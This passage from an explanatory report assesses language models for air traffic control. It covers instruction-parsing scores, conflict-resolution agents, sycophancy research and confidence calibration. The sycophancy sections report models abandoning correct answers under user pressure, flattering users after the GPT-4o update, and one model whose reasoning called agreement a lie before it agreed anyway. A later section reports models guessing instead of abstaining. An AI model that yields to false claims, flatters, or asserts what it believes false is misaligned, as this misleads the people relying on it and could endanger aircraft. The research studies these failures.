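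The usual score for such a test is the number of details the model got right, so a wrong altitude counts much like a wrong name for the next controller. Chang and colleagues asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious each kind of mistake would be, and used the ratings to set weights. Callsign, altitude and runway have a weight of 1, heading 0.8, an attached condition 0.5, frequency 0.4, and the name of the controller to contact 0.2.

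Weights alone don't solve the problem, because several easy details can still make up for a missed altitude. The researchers therefore multiply instead of adding. For each action in an instruction, the score is

score = ∏ (mᵢ + 0.00001)^(wᵢ / W)

where mᵢ is 1 if the model recovered detail i and 0 if it didn't, wᵢ is the weight of that detail, and W is the sum of the weights. If the model gets everything right, the score is 1. If it misses details that carry a third of the weight, the score is 0.00001 to the power of one third, or about 0.02, however well it did on the rest.

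In one example, a model receives the instruction "descend flight level 240" and records level 250. This error scores 0.68 on a weighted average, which looks like a decent pass, but only 0.02 when the scores are multiplied. Confusing the tower with the ground controller is a much less serious mistake, and it scores 0.92 on the weighted average and 0.39 on the multiplied score.

The small constant is arbitrary. If it were 0.001, an output that missed a third of the weight would score 0.1 instead of 0.02, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the instruction was right. But when controllers rated 200 model outputs for whether they preserved the instruction's meaning, their ratings correlated more strongly with the multiplied score (0.68) than with the weighted average (0.59) or the standard measure (0.44).

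GPT-5.4 did best of the eight models when they were given only a description of the task, scoring 0.737 on the standard measure and 0.541 on the multiplied score. Because these measures count somewhat different things, it is fairer to compare the multiplied score with the model's weighted average for the same actions and details, which was 0.774. The gap is then slightly larger. GPT-5.4 recovered everything required in 44 percent of the instructions.

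Conditions account for much of the gap. "Climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" tells the pilot to wait until the aircraft passes a point called RIVER. A model that omits "after RIVER" gets most of the instruction right, but the aircraft may climb into another aircraft's path. When the researchers stopped requiring conditions, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.54 to 0.71.

Strict marking explains part of the gap. A model must put exactly the right words under the right label, so one that labels "turn left heading 280" as a single action loses the mark for the heading, even though the number is there. GPT-5.4 preserved the number in 86 of the 93 instructions that contained a heading, so a program reading its output might still have used the number correctly.

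The models also did much better with a fuller prompt or further training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 0.487 to 0.707 when its prompt included detailed rules and worked examples. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 0.057 to 0.697 after further training that penalised dangerous mistakes more heavily. Both then scored higher than GPT-5.4, which was tested unaided and would probably have improved with a fuller prompt too.

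### Checking a readback

In the second part of the same study, models had to judge whether a pilot had correctly read back the controller's instruction and rate how serious any error was. The researchers wrote 1,000 readbacks, 300 correct and 700 with deliberate errors such as a swapped digit in a callsign or a missing altitude. They did not test GPT-5.4 on this task.

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, correctly judged whether a readback was accurate in 79 percent of cases, and Qwen-Plus did so in 78 percent. These scores are only 8 to 9 points higher than the 70 percent a program would have got by rejecting every readback.

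GPT-4o mini underrated errors far more often than Qwen-Plus did. Of the 700 flawed readbacks, GPT-4o mini rated about 66 percent as less serious than they were, and Qwen-Plus 7 percent. Across all readbacks, including correct ones, which can't be underrated, the figures were 45.9 percent and 4.9 percent. Some of these were small slips, such as calling an extreme error critical. But a controller who used GPT-4o mini to decide which readbacks to worry about would have been falsely reassured about most of the flawed ones.

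Qwen-Plus assigned the right level of risk in only 53 percent of cases, and most of its mistakes exaggerated the danger. Overstating risk is a safer error for a warning system than understating it, until controllers start to ignore the warnings.

GPT-4o mini underrated risk largely because its prompt gave too little instruction. When the prompt explained the levels of risk and gave examples, its rate of underrating fell from 45.9 to 4.9 percent, though its accuracy in judging whether a readback was correct barely changed. Small models with further training judged correctness with about 93 to 95 percent accuracy, which means they still misjudged about one readback in 14 to 20. The test contained far more errors than ordinary radio traffic does.

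### An agent that could see the traffic

The best result for a language model came from an older, apparently simpler experiment. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024), Andriuškevičius and Sun connected GPT-4o to an air traffic simulator and gave it 120 conflicts to resolve, each involving two to four aircraft that would collide if nobody intervened. The best version resolved 119. In the other conflict, the aircraft came closer than the separation standard allows but didn't collide.

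GPT-4o is older than GPT-5.4, which did badly on correctness in the Bay Area test, so a better model can't explain the difference. The 2024 agent had tools, meaning functions in the simulator that it could call. One listed every aircraft's position, heading, height and speed. Another sent commands, and another let the agent watch what happened next, so it could try something else if the first command didn't solve the problem.

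The agent also had a good deal of help with the hardest part of monitoring traffic, which is detecting conflicts. In his thesis version of *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, Andriuskevicius (2024) explains that the simulator's conflict detector gave the agent a list of the pairs of aircraft in danger, how much time they had left, and how close they would come. In one example, three airliners at 30,000 feet are heading for the same point and will lose separation in 195 seconds. The agent reads the list of conflicts, turns one aircraft to a new heading, checks again, and tells another to descend 2,000 feet. Roughly 55 seconds pass between the two checks, which is slow for a controller but was fast enough here.

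The agent's score of 119 out of 120 probably overstates how well it would handle unfamiliar traffic. It could look up notes on similar conflicts it had resolved before, and those notes seem to come from the same 120 scenarios. Without the notes, GPT-4o resolved 112 scenarios and had four collisions and four losses of separation. The researchers then improved the prompts and reran the eight failures, and the agent resolved all of them. They didn't report rerunning the 112 successes, so the new prompts may cause failures in some of those.

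Weaker models had more trouble. Llama 3 70B resolved only 62 of the 120 on its own. A version that split the work among several copies of the model produced one plan that put two aircraft 500 feet apart vertically and described this as "more than the required 2,000 ft". Ordinary software can at least catch this kind of mistake easily.

The task was also much narrower than a controller's. The agent handled one prepared conflict at a time and did not have to coordinate with other sectors. It typed commands that the simulated aircraft obeyed, so the experiment did not test radio communication, in which pilots can mishear instructions.

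Access to traffic information doesn't guarantee good results. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested Qwen-Math-7B, a small language model specialised for mathematics, on delivery drones in the same simulator. At each step the model received a description of a drone and its nearest neighbours and chose whether the drone should accelerate, hold speed or slow down. It controlled 10 drones in each run, while a rule-based program flew the rest.

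Before training on the task, the model chose the action prescribed by the rules 27 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent afterwards. Its drones averaged 3.4 to 4.0 near mid-air collisions per run before training, depending on the layout of the routes, and still averaged 1.0 to 1.9 afterwards.

If errors were independent, a model with 88 percent accuracy would have only about a 28 percent chance of making ten correct choices in a row. Many wrong choices do no harm, but a drone in a crowded corridor has little time to recover from the ones that do. Sharifi and colleagues don't report how many near-collisions would have happened if the rule-based program had flown every drone, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining danger came from the model and how much from the traffic.

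### Maintaining separation and ensuring it

Success in the GPT-4o experiment meant that the aircraft stayed far enough apart. Controllers have to meet a stricter standard. Tests of Hawk and Falcon, the Project Bluebird agents that don't use a language model, show how much difference that makes. In January 2025, Carvell and colleagues tested both agents on exercises from the NATS trainee course. Instructors watched three half-hour runs by each agent and wrote reports, and a certified assessor decided the grades.

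Neither agent lost separation in the runs the assessors describe, but both failed on safety. The assessor found "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured" in Falcon's work. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

A controller maintains separation if aircraft in fact stay far enough apart, which can happen through luck or constant correction. To ensure separation, the controller has to issue clearances that would keep the aircraft apart even if the wind changed, a pilot responded late or an aircraft climbed slowly.

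In an invented example, BAW123 is at level 330 and wants to climb to 370, while AEU666 is cruising at 350 and will come within 5 miles of it in 100 seconds. BAW123 needs to reach level 360 by then, a climb of 3,000 feet. At 2,000 feet a minute this takes 90 seconds, so a program that predicts the flight paths finds no conflict and approves the climb. But if the pilot takes 15 seconds to start climbing, or the aircraft manages only 1,500 feet a minute, the two aircraft lose separation.

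An instructor would mark the clearance as a safety failure even if everything went to plan and no loss of separation was recorded. A careful controller would hold BAW123 below the other aircraft until they had passed each other.

NATS retested a revised Hawk in August 2025. This time it passed on planning, coordination and controlling, and failed only on safety. In coordination, for example, it had earlier let aircraft leave the sector at the wrong levels, but in the new runs they all left at the agreed level. The developers could fix that by giving efficient exits a higher priority. Ensuring separation is harder to program because it involves judging what might go wrong as well as predicting what will happen.

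These grades depend on the instructors' judgement, and instructors don't always agree. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their rankings agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.59. They were about as consistent on the agents as on the trainees, so they don't seem to have found the agents' work harder to judge.

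Hawk and Falcon would have scored perfectly in those runs by the standard of the GPT-4o experiment. Nobody has reported how a NATS instructor would assess GPT-4o's solutions. Some might pass, since an instruction to descend 2,000 feet and stay there is safe once the aircraft has levelled off. But the agent's only goal was to clear the current conflict from the detector's list, and the detector assumed every aircraft would keep its present course and speed.

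### What the tests leave out

None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models of December 2026. The newest models in the Bay Area experiment were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the conflict experiment used a model from 2024. Today's models would very likely be better at understanding instructions, since GPT-5.4 already improved on GPT-5.1's multiplied score, from 0.451 to 0.541 with the same prompt. It is harder to guess from these results how much better they would be at choosing a safe clearance, because no language model has taken a test that measures this properly.

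The tests also divide the controller's job into pieces:

| Test | Could it see the traffic? | Did it handle radio language? | Did anyone grade whether it ensured separation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models on the Bay Area flight | No | Yes | No |
| Models interpreting instructions and readbacks | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o agent with 120 conflicts | Yes | No | No |
| Small model choosing drone speeds | Nearest neighbours only | No | No |
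| Hawk and Falcon, not language models | Yes | No | Yes |

A model could do well in every row and still fail when it had to do everything at once, for instance by working out the right clearance and then leaving out a condition when it spoke. It might also do better than the separate results suggest, because a model that could see the traffic would be less likely to invent aircraft. The Bluebird exercises would be a good way to test this. They accept any agent that can use the simulator's software interface, and the final exercises are hidden, so a model couldn't prepare by studying the answers.

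## Would a model give way to someone who is wrong?

In the tests described so far, nobody argued with the model. Real pilots and supervisors object, insist and sometimes misremember, so a model that chooses the right clearance must also keep to it when they are wrong.

No published experiment on air traffic control seems to have measured whether a model gives way to someone who is wrong. The evidence comes from models answering exam questions, trivia and requests for advice, so any conclusion about controllers is an inference.

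### How training for approval can produce agreement

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the answer they prefer from each pair. A second model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, called the reward, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

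If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, a model trained on their preferences will be rewarded slightly for agreeing. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, and then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer the more truthful answer.

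Training can turn a small preference like this into a large change in behaviour, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the idealised version of RLHF that they analyse,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer 56 percent of the time. In the usual model of such comparisons, agreement then earns an extra reward of ln(56/44), or about 0.24. If β is 5 (a value picked for illustration), training multiplies the odds of agreeing with a false claim by about 3.3. A model that used to agree 20 percent of the time would now agree about 45 percent of the time, but one that used to agree 1 percent of the time would only rise to about 3 percent. The effect is largest where the model was unsure to begin with.

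Early assistants gave way easily. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), all but the smallest model rejected false sums nearly every time but tended to accept the same sums once the user endorsed them. Sharma and colleagues challenged five assistants with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. In an earlier test summarised in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a bare "are you sure?" changed an average of 46 percent of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

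In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on standard tests, and early users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. An operator who judged a controller's assistant mainly by how much controllers liked it could make the same mistake.

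Human approval is only part of the explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, often when agreement was appropriate. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models from different stages of training. Even the base models moved towards a claim in the prompt, and further if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. The base models mostly didn't drop an answer merely because the user objected, but this behaviour appeared with later training. In one model family it was worst after fine-tuning on example answers, and training on preferences then reduced it. So a developer can't assume that removing human ratings would remove the problem.

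### What happens when the user keeps pushing

Newer models resist a single false claim well on some tests. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a supposed expert's confident claim that a wrong option was correct. GPT-4 adopted the wrong option 80 percent of the time and GPT-5 only 4 percent.

That test ended after one message, whereas *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models for up to 25 turns. A language model played a mistaken user who never conceded and made a new argument each time. It read each reply before choosing its next tactic from a list of 24, including appeals to popularity, false logic and emotion. The test used 100 questions that rested on a false belief and 100 that rested on a stereotype. A model counted as having collapsed if it asserted the false belief or stereotype in its own voice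 as a general truth, so partial concessions were excluded.

| Model | False belief, collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

For each model, the false-belief figures include between two and eight questions that the model got wrong in its first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its score. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 percent of sampled turns.

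Tang and colleagues suggest that the models resisted stereotypes better because developers specifically train them not to endorse stereotypes, but don't train them to defend a fact against a persistent user. If so, developers could perhaps train a model to defend the separation between aircraft in the same way.

The models often still had the right answer when they gave way. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars electromagnetically, but after 12 turns it agreed with the user that the lights weigh them. In its written reasoning, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Among the false-belief collapses where the researchers could read the reasoning, it still contained the correct fact in 50 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet 5 and 83 percent for Gemini and DeepSeek. Software that compared the reasoning with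 the reply might catch some of these failures, but it would miss many. Watching for partial concessions wouldn't be enough either, because they did not reliably predict a collapse.

Few people would argue for 25 turns. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in realistic conversations with only five user messages each. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are close to the strongest public models of December 2026. On the 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, failure rates ranged from 26 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27 percent. These rates probably overstate failure in ordinary use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed. But 94 percent of the failures that the judge cited came after the first reply, so a single-message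 test would have missed them.

A system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27 to 3 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64 to 7 percent. The replies also became colder. That matters less in a control room than in most conversations, but a frightened pilot still needs to know that the controller has understood.

A changed answer in any of these percentages may be a correction. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same exchanges with and without the user's challenge, about 760,000 times across eleven models. On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when challenged, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. When a user stated the opposite answer and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no new working, the model changed its answer 98 percent of the time. Overall, Haiku gave up right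 answers more often than wrong ones.

Huang and Zhang also found, using moral questions, that the models most easily swayed by a stated opinion were not the ones most easily swayed by a challenge. A model that keeps its answer when a pilot says "we should be at 350" might still change it when the pilot asks "are you sure about 340?", so a test would have to include both.

### What this could mean on the radio

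Suppose a pilot asks to fly direct to a distant point, and the model refuses because the shortcut crosses a stream of arrivals. The pilot mentions fuel, then passengers with connections, then yesterday's controller, who allowed it. These are new arguments, like the simulated user's challenges in SPINE, but they don't change where the traffic is. No pilot would try 25 times on a busy frequency, so the collapses within five turns matter more here than later ones. A real fuel emergency would justify giving the aircraft priority and moving the arrivals out of its way, but not sending it through them.

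Pressure from a supervisor is harder to judge, because supervisors have a legitimate say in how many aircraft land. At an approach speed of 140 knots, 28 aircraft can land in an hour if they are 5 nautical miles apart, and 35 can if they are 4 miles apart. If a supervisor asks for 35 and the rules allow 4-mile gaps, the model should comply. However senior the supervisor is, the model should refuse if a small aircraft is following a large one whose wake requires a 5-mile gap.

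Official-sounding claims do sway models. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer to a trivia question. The note overturned 45 to 88 percent of correct answers in seven of the eight models tested, and more authoritative wording generally had more effect. A message that "the supervisor has approved 4 miles" might work similarly. The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unaffected by the note but did worst of the four commercial models in SPINE, so passing one kind of test is little evidence that a model will pass the other.

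A pilot may also claim a clearance that nobody gave. Suppose BAW123 reports that it is climbing to level 350 "as cleared", but the model cleared it to 340 and AEU666 is crossing at 350. The model should first stop the climb and work out afterwards who said what. Its exact log of its own transmissions is an advantage over human memory, but the log alone doesn't prove the pilot wrong, because the controller of the previous sector might have given the clearance.

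The model may treat the pilot's account of a record as the record itself. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models a wrong answer that supposedly came from a lookup tool. Most models followed the answer nearly as often when the user reported the tool's result as when the tool returned it directly.

An impostor might not need to pressure the model. Air traffic radio has no authentication, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can use an airliner's callsign. If an impostor using the callsign AEU666 reports having left level 350, even a model that never yields to insistence could believe the report and clear BAW123 to climb. The defence is to check the report against the radar or ask the aircraft to "ident". The pilot then presses a button that makes the aircraft's radar label flash, which someone with only a radio can't do.

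People can fall for impostors too, but they may notice a strange voice or background noise that a written transcript leaves out.

### When the pilot is right

Sometimes the model should give way at once. The pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft, and in an emergency may depart from the rules as far as the emergency requires. A pilot who can't safely follow an instruction answers "unable". The pilot may see a thunderstorm that the controller's display shows poorly, know that the aircraft is too heavy to climb quickly, or smell smoke.

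When a pilot answers "unable", the model should accept that without asking for proof and look for another clearance, because the pilot isn't going to comply and arguing uses up time. But if the pilot requests a particular alternative, the model has to check it against the traffic before granting it, as it would any other clearance.

When a pilot says a clearance is wrong, the model should weigh how often clearances are wrong and how often pilots object to right and wrong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 percent of clearances are wrong, and that pilots object to 70 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 clearances, pilots would object to 14 of the 20 that are wrong and 49 of the 980 that are right. So 14 of the 63 objections, or about 22 percent, would concern a wrong clearance. A clearance that a pilot objects to is therefore about eleven times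 as likely to be wrong as the average clearance, but it is still probably right.

The sensible response is to recheck. If a recheck finds 90 percent of the wrong clearances and rejects 2 percent of the right ones, the 63 objections turn out as follows.

| Response to an objection | Wrong clearances left standing | Right clearances withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Always give way | 0 | 49 |
| Never give way | 14 | 0 |
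| Recheck | About 1 | About 1 |

Always giving way may be less safe than it looks here. The model withdraws every wrong clearance that someone objected to, but it also withdraws the 49 right ones and has to replace them. If it uses whatever the pilot proposed, some of the replacements may be dangerous. None of the three policies helps with the 6 wrong clearances to which nobody objected.

If the pilot only repeats the objection, that adds little evidence that the clearance is wrong. People who have objected once tend to do so again whether or not they are right. If they repeat themselves 95 percent of the time when the clearance is wrong and 85 percent when it is right, a repeat raises the chance of an error only from 22 to 24 percent. An independent objection from someone else, as reliable as the pilot's first, would raise it to 80 percent. A new fact, such as "we can see that aircraft and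 it's at our level", could justify stopping the climb immediately and rechecking afterwards.

By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6's habit of recalculating was roughly right, and models should avoid changing an answer without new working, as Haiku 4.5 tended to do. The recheck also has to use radar data, the log or a fresh calculation, because a model that only rereads the conversation will see the pilot's objection again, perhaps several times.

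### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Most of the known remedies make a model less open to correction in general. In experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted only 27 percent of suggestions from a source that the prompt described as reliable, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet. On half of the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Prompts that warned models only against deferring to users also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

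Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found the same trade-off in 23 open-weight models answering after being told that several other models unanimously disagreed. The strongest published remedy, which asks the model to reflect on its answer, raised the share of correct answers that models kept on a general-knowledge exam by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of correct answers they accepted from the others by 15.3 points. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that remedies applied during training often have a similar trade-off, and that the two behaviours rely on overlapping parts of the model.

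Some evidence suggests that a model can hold firm against users who are wrong without ignoring those who are right. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test conversations, every model changed its position whenever the user supplied good evidence, even with the prompt that put accuracy first. But the evidence in those scenarios may have been unusually clear.

Step-by-step reasoning was the only method that made Hussain and Nielbo's models better both at keeping correct answers and at accepting corrections. On exam subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer themselves, it increased the share of correct answers they kept by 7.2 points and the share of corrections they accepted by 9.6 points. On hard science questions and factual recall, it improved one at the expense of the other, as the other methods did, presumably because the models had no dependable way to check what they were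 told.

This is fairly encouraging for air traffic control, because a model can calculate whether two flight paths conflict, or have other software do it. It can't calculate whether there is smoke in the cockpit, so it has to rely on the pilot for that. A designer could have the system treat a pilot's report about the aircraft as evidence, but recalculate when a pilot gives an opinion about separation from other aircraft. Nobody appears to have tested whether a language model would maintain this distinction during a long shift.

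### Deference to rank at Tenerife

People also give way when they shouldn't. The best-known case in aviation is the collision at Tenerife on 27 March 1977. A KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off in fog while a Pan American 747 was still taxiing on the same runway, and the collision killed 583 people.

The KLM captain was one of the airline's most senior instructors. When he first started to move the throttles forward, the first officer pointed out that they had no clearance, and the captain stopped. Shortly afterwards he began the take-off, still without a clearance, and this time the first officer did not stop him. As the aircraft gathered speed, the flight engineer asked whether the Pan American aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain answered with an emphatic yes, and nobody challenged him further. The Spanish investigators thought his prestige might have made it hard for his colleagues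 to imagine that he could be so badly wrong.

Deference and radio misunderstandings both contributed to the accident. The first officer had told the tower that they were "at take-off", which the controller took to mean they were waiting in position. The controller said "OK" and then told them to stand by, but the Pan American crew transmitted at the same moment and interference covered the instruction to stand by. The Dutch authorities put more weight on these misunderstandings than the Spanish investigators did.

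The exchange in the cockpit shows both failures that matter for a model. The captain dismissed an objection without rechecking, although a call to the tower would have settled it in seconds. The flight engineer had a well-founded doubt but dropped it when a senior colleague sounded sure.

Tenerife and other accidents of the 1970s led to the training now called crew resource management. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United Airlines started a full training programme in 1981. Such programmes teach junior crew members to challenge a captain in increasingly firm steps, and captains to invite and answer those challenges. It is hard to say how many accidents the training has prevented, because aircraft, procedures and warning systems improved over the same period.

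DeepSeek expressed doubt in its reasoning about the traffic lights but gave way in its reply, much as the flight engineer stayed silent despite having doubts. A junior officer, though, may fear embarrassment or a damaged career, and crew training works partly by removing that fear. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. Making the user seem less intimidating may therefore do little to stop a model from deferring.

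A crew also has several people who can doubt a decision independently, a benefit that several copies of a model may not provide. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, a unanimous group of mistaken models overturned 23 percent of correct answers on the general-knowledge exam and 71 percent on factual recall. Adding one correct dissenter reduced the number of correct answers overturned.

The fixed steps of a challenge are easier to transfer, because ordinary software can enforce them. In the earlier example, a controller wrongly believes that AEU666 has turned away and asks the model to clear BAW123 to level 350. The system could keep the warning on the screen until the radar shows the turn, no matter what the controller types or how often. The controller could still overrule the system, but only with the warning in view.

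## Would a model know when it is likely to be wrong?

A model can hand its hard cases to a controller only if it recognises them.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it gives 1,000 answers at 80 percent confidence, about 800 are right. An overconfident model would get fewer right.

### 9,500 instructions at 99 percent

Suppose a model controlling a sector of airspace faces 10,000 decisions. It refers 500 doubtful ones to a human controller and issues the other 9,500 instructions itself, each with a stated confidence of 99 percent. If that figure is accurate, 95 of the instructions are wrong. If the model is right only 97 percent of the time, 285 are wrong. At an assumed 100 decisions an hour, the model issues about one wrong instruction an hour in the first case and about three in the second. Many of these would do little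 harm, such as a wrong frequency that the pilot queries. But the model flags none of them in either case, because it gives them the same 99 percent confidence as the right ones.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

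where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. At 97 percent accuracy, the 9,500 instructions contribute 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.019. If the model judged the 500 doubtful cases accurately, 0.019 is the whole ECE. That sounds small, yet the model makes three times as many unflagged mistakes as its confidence implies.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that gave every answer the same confidence would have an ECE of zero if that confidence equalled its overall accuracy. Its confidence would be no help in choosing which cases to hand over. That also requires discrimination, meaning that the model gives its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

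### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one, but the answer is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models learn how people express confidence rather than how often they are right.

An operator can also check the probabilities that the model computes for every possible next word. In "climb flight level three four zero", it might have given "four" a probability of 90 percent and "five" 8 percent. These figures mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording, and developers of commercial models often don't release them. Asking the model how confident it is may be more reliable. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study of models trained on human feedback in which stated confidence was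 more reliable than the output probabilities.

Other internal signals look more promising. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in the models' internal activity, but the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal made it much better calibrated. So part of the problem may be how models report their confidence, and an operator with access to a model's internals might be able to read the signal directly.

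The remaining method is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This takes longer, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, for instance because the radar data are wrong.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

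"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts its explanation with the training of the base model. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. The paper's analysis of a simplified setting implies that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They typically give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right would average 0.1 points per question by guessing and none by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". Developers try to raise these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

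The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 75 percent means a penalty of 3 points, and 90 percent means 9. An operator might decide that a wrong clearance does 999 times as much harm as a right one does good, compared with handing the case to a person. The threshold would then be 99.9 percent, and the model in the example should have handed over all 9,500 instructions.

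*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in Nature, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions with stated confidence thresholds. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering nothing.

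Another test had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When no threshold was stated, the published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 percent of the questions, while its right answers fell from 49 to 42 percent. That tradeoff would be good for a controller's assistant, but it would lower the model's score on a test that counts only right answers.

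The blogger russabbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, objects that this account confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements, and so misidentifies the source of the errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that tests reward guessing, but argues that this only amplifies errors that more basic limits make inevitable. These disagreements matter less for air traffic control than they might seem to, because a model that can't avoid some errors may still be able to learn which of its answers are doubtful.

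Training experiments suggest that a model can learn to recognize when it is likely to be wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding a model only for right answers often makes its calibration worse, and that adding a reward for accurate confidence improves calibration without reducing accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, most of the remaining errors were in answers given with low confidence. Such a model still makes mistakes, but it can catch most of them by sending its low-confidence answers to a person.

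### Quiz questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions included spatial puzzles, multi-step arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

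The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer at 99 percent confidence scores 0.98, while random guesses with a correctly stated confidence of 25 percent average 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and honestly reporting their confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was among the newest. The Brier score reflects how often a model is right as well as how well calibrated it is, so the ranking doesn't measure calibration alone.

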